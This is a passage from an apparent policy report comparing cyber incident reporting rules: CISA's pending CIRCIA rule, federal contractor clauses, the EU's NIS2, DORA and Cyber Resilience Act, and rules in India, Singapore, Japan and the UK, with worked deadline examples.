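| Recipient | Defense Department | CISA for civilian contracts, Defense Department for defence contracts |
| Follow-up report | Not expressly required | Required if the investigation reveals material gaps |
| Images of affected systems | Kept for at least 90 days | Kept for at least 90 days, unless the government declines them sooner |
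| Subcontractors | Report to the department and give the report number to the company above | Report to the government and notify both the contracting officer and the company above |

The duty to follow up addresses one of the weaknesses that GAO found. The proposal would also make the agency fill in a form for each contract identifying the CUI involved, so contractors would have to guess less. The narrower definition would spare agencies many reports of harmless events, but a contractor that found dormant malicious code might again argue that nobody had yet gained access to anything.

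The proposal would exempt contracts for off-the-shelf products. The council removed a passage on contractors' liability for incidents, and the proposal sets no specific penalties. However, Mayer Brown expects civilian contractors to face the same risks of contract termination, debarment and False Claims Act suits as defence contractors.

The Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 days instead of 72 hours, arguing that the shorter deadline would be difficult and costly to meet. About half of the defence reports missed a deadline of the same length, which supports its claim about difficulty. But a month's delay would make the reports nearly useless as warnings. It would be better to require a short first report and set an enforceable deadline for the second. The proposal sets no such deadline.

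Industry groups also want a single place to report. The US Chamber of Commerce complained that the proposal still seems to have companies report to separate agency contacts, although Wiley and Mayer Brown both read it as sending all civilian reports to CISA. Either way, a company with both civilian and defence contracts could have to report the same intrusion twice. If it also runs critical infrastructure, it may have to file another report with CISA under CIRCIA, unless that law's exception for equivalent reports applies.

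## What would CIRCIA require, and why is its rule unfinished?

CIRCIA would add a general reporting duty to the existing sector rules and contract clauses without repealing any of them. Congress set the deadlines in the law but left CISA to decide which organisations must report and which incidents are serious enough to report. Most of the argument has been about those two decisions, and CISA had not published a final rule by 10 November 2026, more than four years after the law passed.

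### What Congress decided and what it left to CISA

The statute, codified in the U.S. Code as *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022), requires operators to report incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA cannot shorten the 72-hour deadline. Operators must report a ransom payment even if the attack was too minor to report. They must also send updates and preserve relevant data. None of these duties begins until the date CISA sets in its rule.

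When CISA decides which types of organisation must report, it has to weigh how much harm an attack on each type could do, how likely attackers are to target it, and how far an intrusion would help them disrupt critical infrastructure. The law does not mention the size of the organisation.

Congress also limited which incidents CISA can include. An incident must actually have endangered a system or its information, so near misses do not count. It must also have had at least one of several effects, such as a substantial loss of data or a disruption of business. The law describes these effects as a minimum, so CISA has a good deal of room to narrow the duty without going back to Congress, for example by requiring a disruption to last a certain number of hours.

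### Who would have to report

Under CISA's April 2024 proposal, any organisation in one of the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors would have to report if it exceeds the government's size limit for a small business, which varies by industry. A smaller organisation would have to report if it meets one of sixteen sector criteria.

Some of these criteria cover a whole industry. Every bank, telephone company, internet provider and radio broadcaster would have to report, as would every defence contractor bound by the Defense Department's reporting clause. Other criteria have a cut-off:

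- local governments and emergency services that serve at least 50,000 people
- school districts with at least 1,000 students
- hospitals with at least 100 beds, plus small rural hospitals with a special federal status
- water and sewage systems that serve more than 3,300 people.

The sixteen criteria do not match the sixteen sectors. Elections technology has its own criterion, but food and agriculture, dams, and commercial facilities such as hotels and stadiums have none. The rule would usually cover a food company only if it were large.

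### Which incidents would count

An operator would have to report a cyber incident that leads to any one of four effects:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in its systems
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services
- unauthorised access that came through a cloud provider, another outside company that runs its systems or holds its data, or a compromised product in its supply chain.

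The last two tests for a "substantial cyber incident" are broader than that term suggests. Neither requires the disruption or the compromise of a supplier to be "significant", although *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) summarises them that way. Read literally, they would cover a short interruption to one office's work, or an intruder who entered through a supplier and took nothing.

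The proposed rule would not require operators to report failed attacks, which makes it narrower than the electricity standard. It would also exclude security tests the operator requested, lawful government activity, and mere threats to disrupt a system if the victim doesn't pay.

### What one water utility would have to do

The proposal describes four types of report.

| Report | When an operator owes it | Deadline |
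|---|---|---|
| Incident report | It has had a reportable incident | 72 hours after it reasonably believes the incident occurred |
| Ransom payment report | It paid a ransom, or somebody paid on its behalf | 24 hours after the payment |
| Joint report | It paid within the 72 hours and chooses to report both events together | 72 hours after it reasonably believes the incident occurred |
| Supplemental report | It has substantial new information, or paid after filing an incident report | Promptly, or within 24 hours of a payment |

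Suppose ransomware locks the billing and customer account computers at a water utility that serves 40,000 people, while the treatment plant keeps running. The utility would be covered regardless of its size as a business because it serves more than 3,300 people. The attack meets the availability test if the loss is substantial, and it meets the business test because the utility cannot send bills. It would probably also meet the safety test if the attackers had reached the plant's controls and forced staff to run the pumps by hand.

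If managers first reasonably believed at noon on Monday that the incident was reportable, the incident report would be due by noon on Thursday. If the utility paid the ransom at noon on Tuesday, it would have until noon on Wednesday to report the payment separately, or until noon on Thursday to file a joint report covering both the incident and the payment. If it filed the incident report on Thursday and paid at noon on Friday, it would owe a supplemental report by noon on Saturday.

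The incident report would have to identify the utility and describe the affected systems, including their technical details and physical location. It would also have to cover when the attack began, how the attackers got in, which flaws they exploited, what defences the utility had, and how the attack affected its operations. The utility would have to supply threat indicators and a copy of the malicious software if it has one. A ransom payment report would also include the amount paid, the attackers' payment instructions, including any virtual currency address, and whether the key they supplied unlocked the files.

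This is a lot to ask of a small utility in three days, but it would only have to provide available information. It could authorise someone else, such as its security company, to file the reports, but it would remain responsible for them. A utility owned by a town would have to file the same reports, though CISA could not subpoena it if it failed to do so.

The utility would then have to keep its evidence for at least two years after its last required report, compared with 90 days for defence contractors. The proposal lists ten kinds of record, including messages exchanged with the attackers, system logs, copies of computer memory and any report by outside investigators. The utility would not have to create records it does not already have. An operator that satisfies CIRCIA by reporting to another agency would still have to preserve its records.

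### Where the estimates come from

CISA estimated that 316,244 organisations would have to report, and that they would send 210,525 reports by the end of 2033. No existing programme was similar enough to base a forecast on, so the agency combined several partial sources.

CISA assumed that 5 percent of operators would file an incident report each year, for a total of 15,812 reports. It chose this figure after looking at voluntary reports to CISA, mandatory reports to the defence and energy departments, and a commercial study of cyber losses. Defence contractors filed at a rate of only 0.725 percent, and the same rate under CIRCIA would produce about 2,300 incident reports a year. That rate is probably too low to use as a guide, because some contractors found malicious code from the SolarWinds hack and did not report it.

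The forecast for ransom payments is weaker. Critical infrastructure organisations made 649 ransomware complaints to the FBI in 2021 and 870 in 2022, and CISA extended a straight line through those two points to 2033. It then assumed that every victim pays. That assumption overstates the number of payments, but complaints to the FBI are voluntary, so they undercount attacks. Nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

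CISA also assumed that half of all incidents would lead to a supplemental report. It varied its assumptions about incidents, joint reports and updates to get a range of 83,760 to 463,850 reports. Its total of 210,525 is out of date because it includes about 25,500 reports in 2026. Without them, the same method gives about 185,000 by the end of 2033.

CISA expected reading the rule to account for about $1.1 billion of the estimated $1.4 billion cost to industry. It assumed that each operator would need 13 hours to understand its duties, and that another 12.9 million organisations would each spend about 15 minutes finding out that the rule does not apply to them. Filling in the reports would cost only $79 million, and storing evidence accounts for most of the rest.

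CISA reached the $79 million by assuming that each incident report takes three hours and costs about $259. Three hours looks optimistic given how much detail CISA wants. But even if every report took four times as long, reporting would still cost less than a third as much as reading the rule.

The government's share is $1.2 billion, mainly for the staff and technology to receive, analyse and share the reports. CISA expected to need $115.9 million a year, or about $4,500 for each report it forecast for 2026.

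### Is the rule too broad?

Companies and trade groups sent hundreds of comments on the proposal. Many asked for a narrower scope, a lighter burden, clearer terms and a better fit with other federal reporting rules, according to CISA's regulatory agenda, as reported by MeriTalk. Fein and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Covington & Burling, heard similar complaints at CISA's public meetings in June 2026. Several speakers warned again that low-value reports would overwhelm CISA. The proposal could lead to such reports because companies may have to report an incident even when the affected systems have nothing to do with an essential service. A large hospital company, for example, might have to report an attack that disrupted only its marketing department.

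Congress wanted broad coverage so that one agency could see attacks across every sector. CISA said a much narrower rule would defeat this purpose and save the government little, because the government would have to build most of the technology regardless of how many organisations reported.

By CISA's own figures, its proposed rule would cover only about 2.4 percent of organisations in critical infrastructure sectors, which weakens the criticism that it would regulate nearly everyone. But most of the covered organisations would be small businesses that meet a sector criterion, and many of these businesses have no lawyer or security specialist on staff.

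Many speakers at the June meetings wanted CISA to drop the size route. That seems a poor choice for a law about critical infrastructure, because it would exempt large food companies that meet no other criterion, and an attack on one of them could affect the food supply across the country. It would also remove fewer organisations than the speakers may have expected, since CISA estimated that the size route accounts for only about 6 percent of those covered, or roughly 19,000.

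A higher threshold would address the complaint about low-value reports more directly. CISA could require a disruption to last a minimum time or to affect an essential service, and the statute appears to allow both. But some quiet intrusions would then go unreported, including some that might have helped CISA connect attacks on different victims. Clearer wording would reduce the cost of reading the rule, since most of those 12.9 million organisations only need to find out that it doesn't apply to them.

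Some speakers also objected to the contents of the reports, because a collection of documents describing operators' networks, defences and unrepaired weaknesses would be very useful to an attacker who stole it. CISA acknowledged the concern and invited suggestions for how to ask for less information. When speakers complained about having to provide so much within 72 hours, CISA pointed out that operators could add missing details in a supplemental report. GAO found that defence contractors seldom send follow-up reports, which gives some reason to doubt that operators would do so, though CIRCIA would make these reports compulsory.

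### How the rule fell behind

The law gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA published the proposal on 4 April 2024, about three weeks after the deadline, so the final rule was due in early October 2025. In *CIRCIA*, a Congressional Research Service brief, Jaikaran (2024) expected a final rule in 2025 that would take effect in 2026. CISA assumed the same timeline in its cost estimates.

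CISA had given up on meeting the deadline before it arrived. In August 2025, the government briefly posted a regulatory agenda that moved the final rule to May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). It officially released the agenda on 4 September, still with the May 2026 date, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA delays cyber incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure*.

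In February 2026 CISA announced public town hall meetings for 9 March to 2 April. They were to be a "limited additional opportunity" to comment on the rule's scope and burden, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Then funding for the Department of Homeland Security lapsed, and CISA could not hold them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) warned that the lapse would probably also delay the final rule.

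The lapse delayed CISA's meetings from March to June, but it didn't cause the missed October deadline, because CISA had already postponed the rule the previous summer. The disagreement over scope probably contributed more to the delay. CISA received the last formal comments in July 2024, and nearly two years later it was still asking how to narrow the rule.

CISA made few promises at the June meetings. When speakers asked for a narrower rule, officials repeatedly asked them for exact wording, examples or objective criteria, according to Fein and colleagues. This was sensible, because "report only serious incidents" is hard to turn into a legal test. The lawyers took the officials' requests as a sign that CISA was considering clarifications, but they did not expect the requirements to change substantially.

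In early July the government set September as the new target. CISA was also short of staff and was preparing to fill hundreds of critical vacancies while it finished the rule, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*. It will need many of the new staff to analyse the reports once they arrive. CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October, one day after the target month ended and less than four months after the June meetings began.

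### What remained unknown

The White House budget office reviews major rules before agencies publish them and does not release the draft text. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a 6 October 2026 post by the law firm Wiley, said it was unclear how much CISA had changed its proposal. Companies could still ask to meet officials during the review, but they would have to make their case without seeing the draft.

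The public therefore did not know whether CISA had kept the size-based criterion, raised the threshold, or cut the contents of the reports and the two-year duty to keep records. Fein and colleagues also thought it unclear whether the rule would apply to foreign companies or to infrastructure outside the United States. CISA had not said which existing reports to other agencies would satisfy CIRCIA. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said only that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

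While the rule was under review, CISA improved the form that organisations use for voluntary reports. On the new version, announced on 9 November, organisations indicate whether an incident involved malicious software, hacking techniques, an insider, or social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. They describe the attackers' behaviour using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking methods. CISA can match two reports more easily when both victims choose the same catalogue entry than when each describes the attack in its own words.

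Under the proposed rule, CISA would also collect reports through an online form, so the new form could serve as a trial run. But Mascellino reported that CISA did not mention CIRCIA in its announcement or say whether operators would use this form under the final rule.

The start date depends on the review, which can take up to 90 days. A full 90-day review would end on 30 December 2026. The rule can't take effect until 60 days after CISA publishes it, so in that case the reporting duty would begin at the end of February 2027 at the earliest.

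## How does staged reporting work under the EU's NIS and NIS2 directives?

The European Union already requires operators in many industries to report serious incidents, as CIRCIA is meant to do in the United States. The EU set out this duty in two directives, NIS in 2016 and NIS2 in 2022. A directive sets out what the laws of the 27 member states must achieve, and each state writes its own law. An operator reports under its own country's rules, usually to that country's authorities.

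### What went wrong with the 2016 directive

Under NIS, each government drew up a list of "operators of essential services", which had to report any incident that significantly affected the continuity of their service. Reports were due "without undue delay", but the directive set no deadline in hours. It named three factors for judging an incident (the number of users affected, how long it lasted and how large an area it reached) but gave no figures for them, so countries set their own thresholds.

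Online marketplaces, search engines and cloud companies came under lighter rules, with high reporting thresholds that the European Commission, the EU's executive, set for the whole EU. An outage counted if users lost more than 5 million user-hours of service, whereas the American telecoms threshold is equivalent to only 15,000.

The Commission reviewed the directive in 2020 and found that countries had applied it very differently. One country had left major hospitals outside the rules, while another had included almost every health care provider. Governments also shared too little information with each other. An attack on hospitals in both countries could have produced many reports in one and none in the other, making it hard to spot a campaign.

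NIS2 removes most of the discretion over who must report. It covers eighteen critical sectors, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026). Within those sectors, it generally applies to every organisation with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover, and to some smaller ones, such as telecoms networks. The directive divides these organisations into "essential" and "important" entities. Authorities supervise essential entities more closely, but both groups have the same reporting duties.

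### From early warning to final report

Article 23 of NIS2 requires operators to report "significant" incidents. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption to the operator's services, severe financial loss, or considerable damage to other people or organisations, whether or not that damage is financial.

The words "capable of causing" make this test broader in one respect than CIRCIA's, which requires an actual effect. A hospital would probably have to report under NIS2 if it found an intruder who could have shut down its patient records but had not yet done so.

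The hospital would report in stages:

| Stage | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware of the significant incident | Whether the hospital suspects a malicious act, and whether the incident could affect other countries |
| Incident notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | A first assessment of severity and impact, with threat indicators if available |
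| Intermediate report | When the authority asks for one | An update on the situation |
| Final report | One month after submitting the incident notification | A detailed description, the likely cause, the countermeasures and any effect on other countries |

If the hospital is still dealing with the attack when the final report is due, it sends a progress report instead, then sends the final report within a month of finishing its handling of the incident. Companies that provide electronic signatures and similar "trust services" have a shorter deadline for the full incident notification, which they must send within 24 hours if the incident affects those services.

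NIS2 describes its reporting stages as a compromise between fast reports, which help to contain an attack and let the victim ask for help, and detailed reports, which let other operators learn from it. The directive also tells governments to keep reporting from drawing staff away from handling the incident, but it does not explain how.

The early warning requires little information by design. It only has to make the authority aware of the incident and let the operator ask for help, so it may contain nothing that another hospital could search for in its own logs. Threat indicators are not due until the 72-hour notification, which has the same deadline as CIRCIA's first report. The early warning therefore helps the victim, and neighbouring countries that might need to prepare, more than it helps other operators in the same country.

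The final report addresses a different problem, the kind of missing follow-up that GAO found among American defence contractors. NIS2 requires a full account of the incident by a set deadline.

Operators send all of these reports to the national CSIRT or to another authority the country has chosen, such as an energy regulator. A regulator that receives a notification must forward it to the CSIRT. When an incident affects more than one country, the authorities must alert the other countries and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, while protecting the operator's confidential information. Every three months, each country sends ENISA an anonymised summary of the notifications it received.

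The operator may also have to tell its customers if the incident is likely to harm their service. After consulting the operator, the authorities can inform the public or make the operator do so. The authorities do not automatically bring in the police, and under NIS2, governments are only asked to encourage operators to report suspected serious crimes.

### What counts as significant for a cloud company

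NIS2 sets no numerical thresholds for words such as "severe" and "considerable", so they leave a lot to judgement. The Commission has set thresholds for cloud companies, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and several other digital businesses, many of which work across borders. Hospitals, power companies and most other operators still rely on the general test and anything their own country adds to it.

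The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) makes an incident significant for any of these digital businesses if it has caused or could cause one of the following:

- a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower
- the theft of the company's trade secrets
- a death or considerable damage to someone's health.

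Suspected malicious access also counts if it could severely disrupt operations. The regulation's introduction gives the example of an attacker who has established access to a network in order to disrupt services later. The American defence contractors that found dormant SolarWinds code and did not report it were in a similar situation.

The 5 percent figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €10 million, because above that level €500,000 is the lower amount. A company with a turnover of €2 million would reach the threshold at €100,000. Losses include overtime, lost revenue, compensation to customers and the cost of lawyers and investigators, but not fines, insurance premiums or later security improvements.

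Each type of business also has its own thresholds. A cloud service outage is significant if the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. A partial outage is significant if it lasts more than an hour and affects more than 5 percent of the service's users in the EU or more than 1 million of them, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a cloud storage company has 400,000 users in the EU and an annual turnover of €40 million. At 9:00 on Monday morning, a faulty software update locks 30,000 of those users out of their files. Engineers fix the problem at 10:45, and the outage costs the company €60,000 in overtime and refunds.

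The company must report the outage because it affected 7.5 percent of users for an hour and three quarters, even though the loss is far below €500,000 and nobody attacked the company. It would not have to report the same interruption if it had been planned maintenance.

The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that the incident is significant. According to the regulation's introduction, this is when an initial assessment gives the company "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred. If staff confirmed the figures at 10:15, after the outage had lasted more than an hour, the early warning would be due by 10:15 on Tuesday and the incident notification by 10:15 on Thursday. The company must assess suspicious events promptly, including those that a customer or journalist reports, so it cannot delay the deadlines by declining to investigate.

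The outage caused 52,500 lost user-hours, about 1 percent of the old reporting threshold for digital companies. Under the new thresholds, companies will therefore have to report many outages that they did not have to report under the 2016 rules.

If the engineers had fixed the problem in 50 minutes, the company would not have had to report it. If the same fault had then returned within six months, the company would have had to treat the two outages as one significant incident, but only if their combined cost passed the financial threshold. If an intruder had read a single customer's files, the incident would have been significant straight away, because the regulation sets no minimum number of users for a suspected malicious breach of a cloud service's data.

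When counting affected users, the company must include its direct customers and the people who use the service through a business customer, such as an employer. If it cannot calculate the number, it must use its estimate of the possible maximum.

### The faster clock for banks

NIS2 lists banking among its sectors, but banks report under a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Sector rules that are at least as strict as NIS2 take precedence over it. Since 17 January 2025, DORA's reporting duties have replaced those in NIS2 for banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and other financial businesses.

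A bank must first classify the incident. An incident is "major" if it affects services that support critical functions and either involves malicious access to the bank's systems that could lead to data loss or passes at least two thresholds from a list. These thresholds include affecting more than 10 percent of the clients who use the service, more than two hours of downtime for a critical function, and costs above €100,000.

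The bank must send an initial notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If it realises only later that the incident is major, it has four hours from that point. It must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the initial notification, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate report. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) prescribes standard forms for these reports, whereas an American bank can notify its regulator by telephone.

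These deadlines are much tighter than the American 36-hour deadline, which starts only when a bank decides an incident is serious enough to report. DORA's 24-hour limit gives a European bank less room to delay, although the exception for late classification still leaves some.

A bank sends its reports to its financial supervisor, which passes information to the European financial authorities and to the national bodies responsible for NIS2. If the bank kept its files with the cloud company in the example, the cloud company would report the outage under NIS2, and the bank would have to decide separately whether the effect on its own business was major.

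### When the product maker has to report

An operator can report only what it sees in its own systems. If attackers use a flaw in a widely sold firewall to enter dozens of companies, the firewall's maker may be the first to recognise the pattern. Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act therefore gives manufacturers their own reporting duty, which took effect on 11 September 2026.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty applies to hardware and software that connects to a network, from laptops and phone apps to industrial sensors. It includes older products still available in the EU, even though they are exempt from the act's design rules, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre.

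Manufacturers must report two kinds of event. The first is an "actively exploited vulnerability", a flaw that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used to get into somebody's system. A flaw that a researcher has found but nobody has exploited does not count. The second is a severe incident affecting the product's security. *Get Ready*, by Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, explains that this includes an incident that leads to the introduction of malicious code.

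The SolarWinds hack would have met that description, but the new duty would probably have made little difference because the company warned its customers within about two days of hearing from FireEye. The duty should matter more when a manufacturer would prefer to say nothing until it has a fix.

The first two deadlines resemble those of NIS2, with an early warning due within 24 hours of learning of the event and a fuller notification within 72. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. For an exploited flaw, it is due 14 days after a fix or other mitigating measure becomes available, so it never falls due if the manufacturer doesn't produce one. Werry and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Skadden, note that the reporting duty does not strictly require manufacturers to fix the flaws they report. The act's rules on handling vulnerabilities apply only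 from December 2027. Until then, manufacturers are under pressure to fix a flaw mainly because they have reported it to the authorities and must separately inform affected users.

Manufacturers report through a single online platform that ENISA runs. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a report normally goes at the same time to ENISA and the CSIRT of the country where the manufacturer mainly makes its cybersecurity decisions. That CSIRT then forwards the report to the CSIRTs of the other countries where the product is available.

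Details of an unfixed flaw that attackers are using could do great damage if they leaked. In exceptional circumstances, the CSIRT that first receives them can therefore delay passing them on, and the manufacturer can ask it to do so. ENISA receives only partial information during the delay. This reduces the risk of a leak but leaves other countries uninformed while attackers may be using the flaw there.

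The platform still had some early problems in October 2026. It calculated the second deadline as 48 hours after the early warning, so it could show a report as overdue too soon. NCSC Ireland's guide contains the same error. The act allows 72 hours from awareness, so a manufacturer that sends its early warning after two hours has another 70, not 48. Large manufacturers also had to enter each report by hand because ENISA had not yet provided a way for their systems to submit reports automatically.

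ENISA's October update did not give the number of reports received, and its first report on trends is not due until September 2028. NCSC Ireland tells manufacturers to report a flaw in a third-party component once they confirm that it affects their product. One flaw in popular shared software could therefore produce hundreds of reports, so any early count will need careful reading.

Companies that both make products and run essential services may have duties under several of these laws. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard warns that the deadlines are "only superficially similar" and that the thresholds and recipients differ.

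### Where NIS2 is in force

DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act are regulations and apply directly throughout the EU, but NIS2 required national parliaments to write it into their own law by 17 October 2024. Most missed the deadline. The European Commission's press release *Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2 Directive* (November 2024) announced legal proceedings against 23 of the 27 countries. Only six countries had finished by January 2025, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

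On 8 July 2026 the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice and asked it to fine them until they complied. Ireland's NIS2 law was still a draft, so an Irish electricity company did not yet have to send the NIS2 early warning, although an Irish bank had to send its first report of a major incident within hours under DORA.

The Dutch law took effect five weeks later, on 15 August, according to Gemeente.nu's *Cyberbeveiligingswet van kracht* (2026), an article for local governments. Monterie's *Helft organisaties mist deadline registratie Cyberbeveiligingswet (NIS2)* (2026) reports that only 2,942 of an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 organisations had registered with the authorities by the evening of 13 August. The article's headline gives the share that missed the deadline as half, but these figures put it nearer two thirds. Organisations that have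 not registered may also not know that they have to report incidents.

The Commission has proposed further changes to the rules. One proposal would create a single EU portal for incident reports without altering NIS2's thresholds or deadlines, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. Another, from 20 January 2026, would amend NIS2 itself. CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, says the amendment is meant to increase legal clarity and make compliance easier.

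The January proposal is also meant to streamline data collection on ransomware attacks. Article 23 does not mention ransoms, so an operator can comply without disclosing whether it paid one. CIRCIA requires a separate report of any ransom payment, and CISA's draft rule would require details that investigators can use to trace the money. Any new ransomware questions in NIS2 would take longer to apply to operators than a change to DORA, because member states would first have to write them into national law.

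## How do the rules in India, Australia, the UK and elsewhere in Asia differ?

Outside the United States and the European Union, deadlines for the first report range from one hour in China to 72 hours in the UK. The laws also differ in who must report and what the government does next. Some governments mainly want a central view of attacks. Others put more weight on supervising operators and helping victims, learning about ransom payments, or keeping the state in control of the response. Each law serves several purposes, so this grouping involves some judgement.

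| Country or territory | Who reports | First report due | Main recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Almost every company and public body | 6 hours after noticing the incident | National response team, CERT-In |
| Singapore | Owners of designated critical systems | 2 hours after becoming aware | Commissioner of Cybersecurity |
| Japan | Designated infrastructure companies | Set by ministerial rules | Sector minister and prime minister |
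| UK | Operators of essential services | 72 hours after becoming aware (24 under a pending bill) | Sector regulator |
| Hong Kong | Designated operators | 12 hours if serious, otherwise 48 | Commissioner of Critical Infrastructure |
| South Korea | Telecoms and online service companies | 24 hours after becoming aware | Science ministry or its internet security agency |
| Australia | Operators of specified infrastructure | 12 hours if essential services are disrupted, otherwise 72 | Australian Signals Directorate |
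| China | All network operators, for incidents above a set grade | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Sector authority and police, or provincial internet regulator |

### Central monitoring in India

India's rule covers far more organisations than a critical infrastructure law normally would. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) issued it on 28 April 2022 in *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act*. Service providers, data centres, government organisations and every "body corporate" must report incidents within six hours, and "body corporate" includes small firms and sole traders. Before the directions, organisations had to report "within a reasonable time", according to Hunton's *India to require cybersecurity incident reporting within six hours*.

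India's directions set no minimum impact for reporting an incident. They list twenty types of incident, up from eleven in the earlier rules, according to Linklaters' *India new and onerous cyber security framework and breach reporting obligations*. These range from serious attacks on critical infrastructure and digital payment systems to common incidents such as phishing, fake mobile apps and unauthorised access to a social media account. The list also includes "targeted scanning/probing" of critical networks, so an operator may have to report an attempt even if the attacker never got in.

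A list of reportable incidents is easier to apply than a test of harm, at least in the first few hours. A hospital that finds ransomware can see at once that ransomware is on the list, but may need days to work out how many patients the attack affected. However, the list applies equally to one infected laptop and a regional blackout, so if read literally, it would require organisations to send CERT-In an enormous number of trivial reports.

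India's deadline runs from when the organisation notices the incident or is told about it. Indian law defines a cyber security incident as a "real or suspected" adverse event, so an organisation probably can't wait, as some American defence contractors did, for its investigators to confirm an attack.

Organisations must also keep logs of all their computer systems for 180 days and set their clocks to a common time source. Data centres, cloud companies and virtual private network (VPN) services, which hide users' internet addresses, must keep each customer's name, contact details and assigned internet addresses for at least five years after the customer leaves. CERT-In can order an organisation to supply information in "near real-time".

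CERT-In has published its reasons for most of these choices. According to the directions, the information needed to analyse incidents was sometimes missing or not readily available, which explains the logging requirement. CERT-In's *FREQUENTLY ASKED QUESTIONS (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022* explains that investigators can't reconstruct an attack across several organisations if the organisations' clocks disagree. It also calls it imperative that "all incidents are tracked and investigated to deduce inter-linkages between them". None of these governments has stated the aim of central monitoring more clearly. Neither document explains why the deadline is six hours instead of twelve or twenty-four.

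Eleven industry associations from several countries objected to the directions in May 2022 and asked CERT-In for 72 hours to report incidents and a narrower list of what must be reported. Several VPN companies, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, removed their servers from India rather than record their customers' identities.

CERT-In published its answers on 18 May 2022, partly in response to the criticism, according to Conventus Law, a legal news service. They soften the directions in three ways:

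- The six-hour deadline applies to listed incidents that also meet a further test, such as severe attacks on public information infrastructure, large-scale or very frequent intrusions, and incidents that affect human safety. Data breaches and leaks also qualify, whatever their size.
- An organisation can report what it knows within six hours and send the rest "within reasonable time".
- Organisations can store their logs abroad if they can produce them for CERT-In in a reasonable time, although the directions say that logs must stay within Indian jurisdiction.

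Under the first of these changes, the six-hour deadline no longer seems to apply to a company with one phishing email, which is on the list but is neither severe nor large-scale. Linklaters also reads the answers as adding a threshold of seriousness. However, the document describes itself as "not a legal document" and says it cannot change the law. A company that relies on the softer version is therefore trusting CERT-In to follow its own advice, a risk that amending the directions would have reduced.

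The answers do less to ease concerns about duplicate reports. Any organisation that notices an incident must report it and cannot transfer that duty by contract. If attackers break into a data centre, and the operator and ten of its customers notice, CERT-In could receive eleven reports of one attack. This duplicates work for the companies, but it helps an agency that wants to see how incidents connect, because each customer sees a different part of the attack.

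In India, failing to comply can lead to up to a year in prison, a harsher penalty than most American and European rules carry. Parliament raised the maximum fine from 100,000 rupees to 10 million rupees in 2023. CERT-In says it will use these penalties reasonably, and only when non-compliance is deliberate.

### Singapore and Japan

Singapore also collects reports centrally, but from a much smaller group. Its Cybersecurity Act of 2018 applies mainly to systems in eleven sectors that the Commissioner of Cybersecurity has designated as critical. Their owners must make a first report within two hours of becoming aware of an incident. Amendments passed in 2024 extended the duty to incidents at suppliers whose systems connect to the critical one, and to other computers that the owner controls. The change reflects how intruders often reach a well-defended system through a weaker one next to it.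 In July 2025 the government disclosed that a sophisticated group of hackers, UNC3886, was attacking the country's critical infrastructure, and then said that owners would have to report any suspected attack by such a group. The act gives no reason for the two-hour deadline, but its design suggests that the deadline is practical only because it applies to so few organisations and the commissioner already knows who they are.

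Japan passed two "active cyber defence" laws in May 2025. They require designated companies in sectors such as electricity, telecoms and banking to report intrusions into important computers, and events that could lead to one, to their sector's minister and the prime minister. The companies must also tell the government which important computer products they use, so that officials can warn them of flaws. The main law leaves the deadline for reports to ministerial rules and required the government to bring the reporting duty into force by late November 2026. The laws also let the government analyse some internet traffic that crosses Japan's borders, and let the police and armed forces break into attackers' servers to disable them. None of the other countries here links incident reporting so closely to disabling attackers' servers. A report that identifies such a server could help the government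 choose a target as well as warn other companies, although the law presents reporting mainly as cooperation between government and industry.

### Supervision and help for victims in the UK

The UK wrote its rules to implement the EU's 2016 directive and kept them after leaving the EU. Under *The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2018), an operator of an essential service must tell its regulator about any incident that has a significant impact on the continuity of that service. The operator must report without undue delay, as under the directive, and within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a limit the UK added. It judges the impact by the directive's three factors.

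These rules do not cover intrusions that leave services running. If hackers spend six months inside a water company's control system and learn how to shut off the pumps, the company does not have to report anything as long as the water keeps flowing.

The UK government introduced the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2025) on 12 November 2025. It would require operators to send a short first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a reportable incident, and a full notification within 72 hours of becoming aware. Operators would send both to their regulator and, at the same time, to the UK's national CSIRT, which is part of the National Cyber Security Centre. At present, the regulator receives the report first and passes it on.

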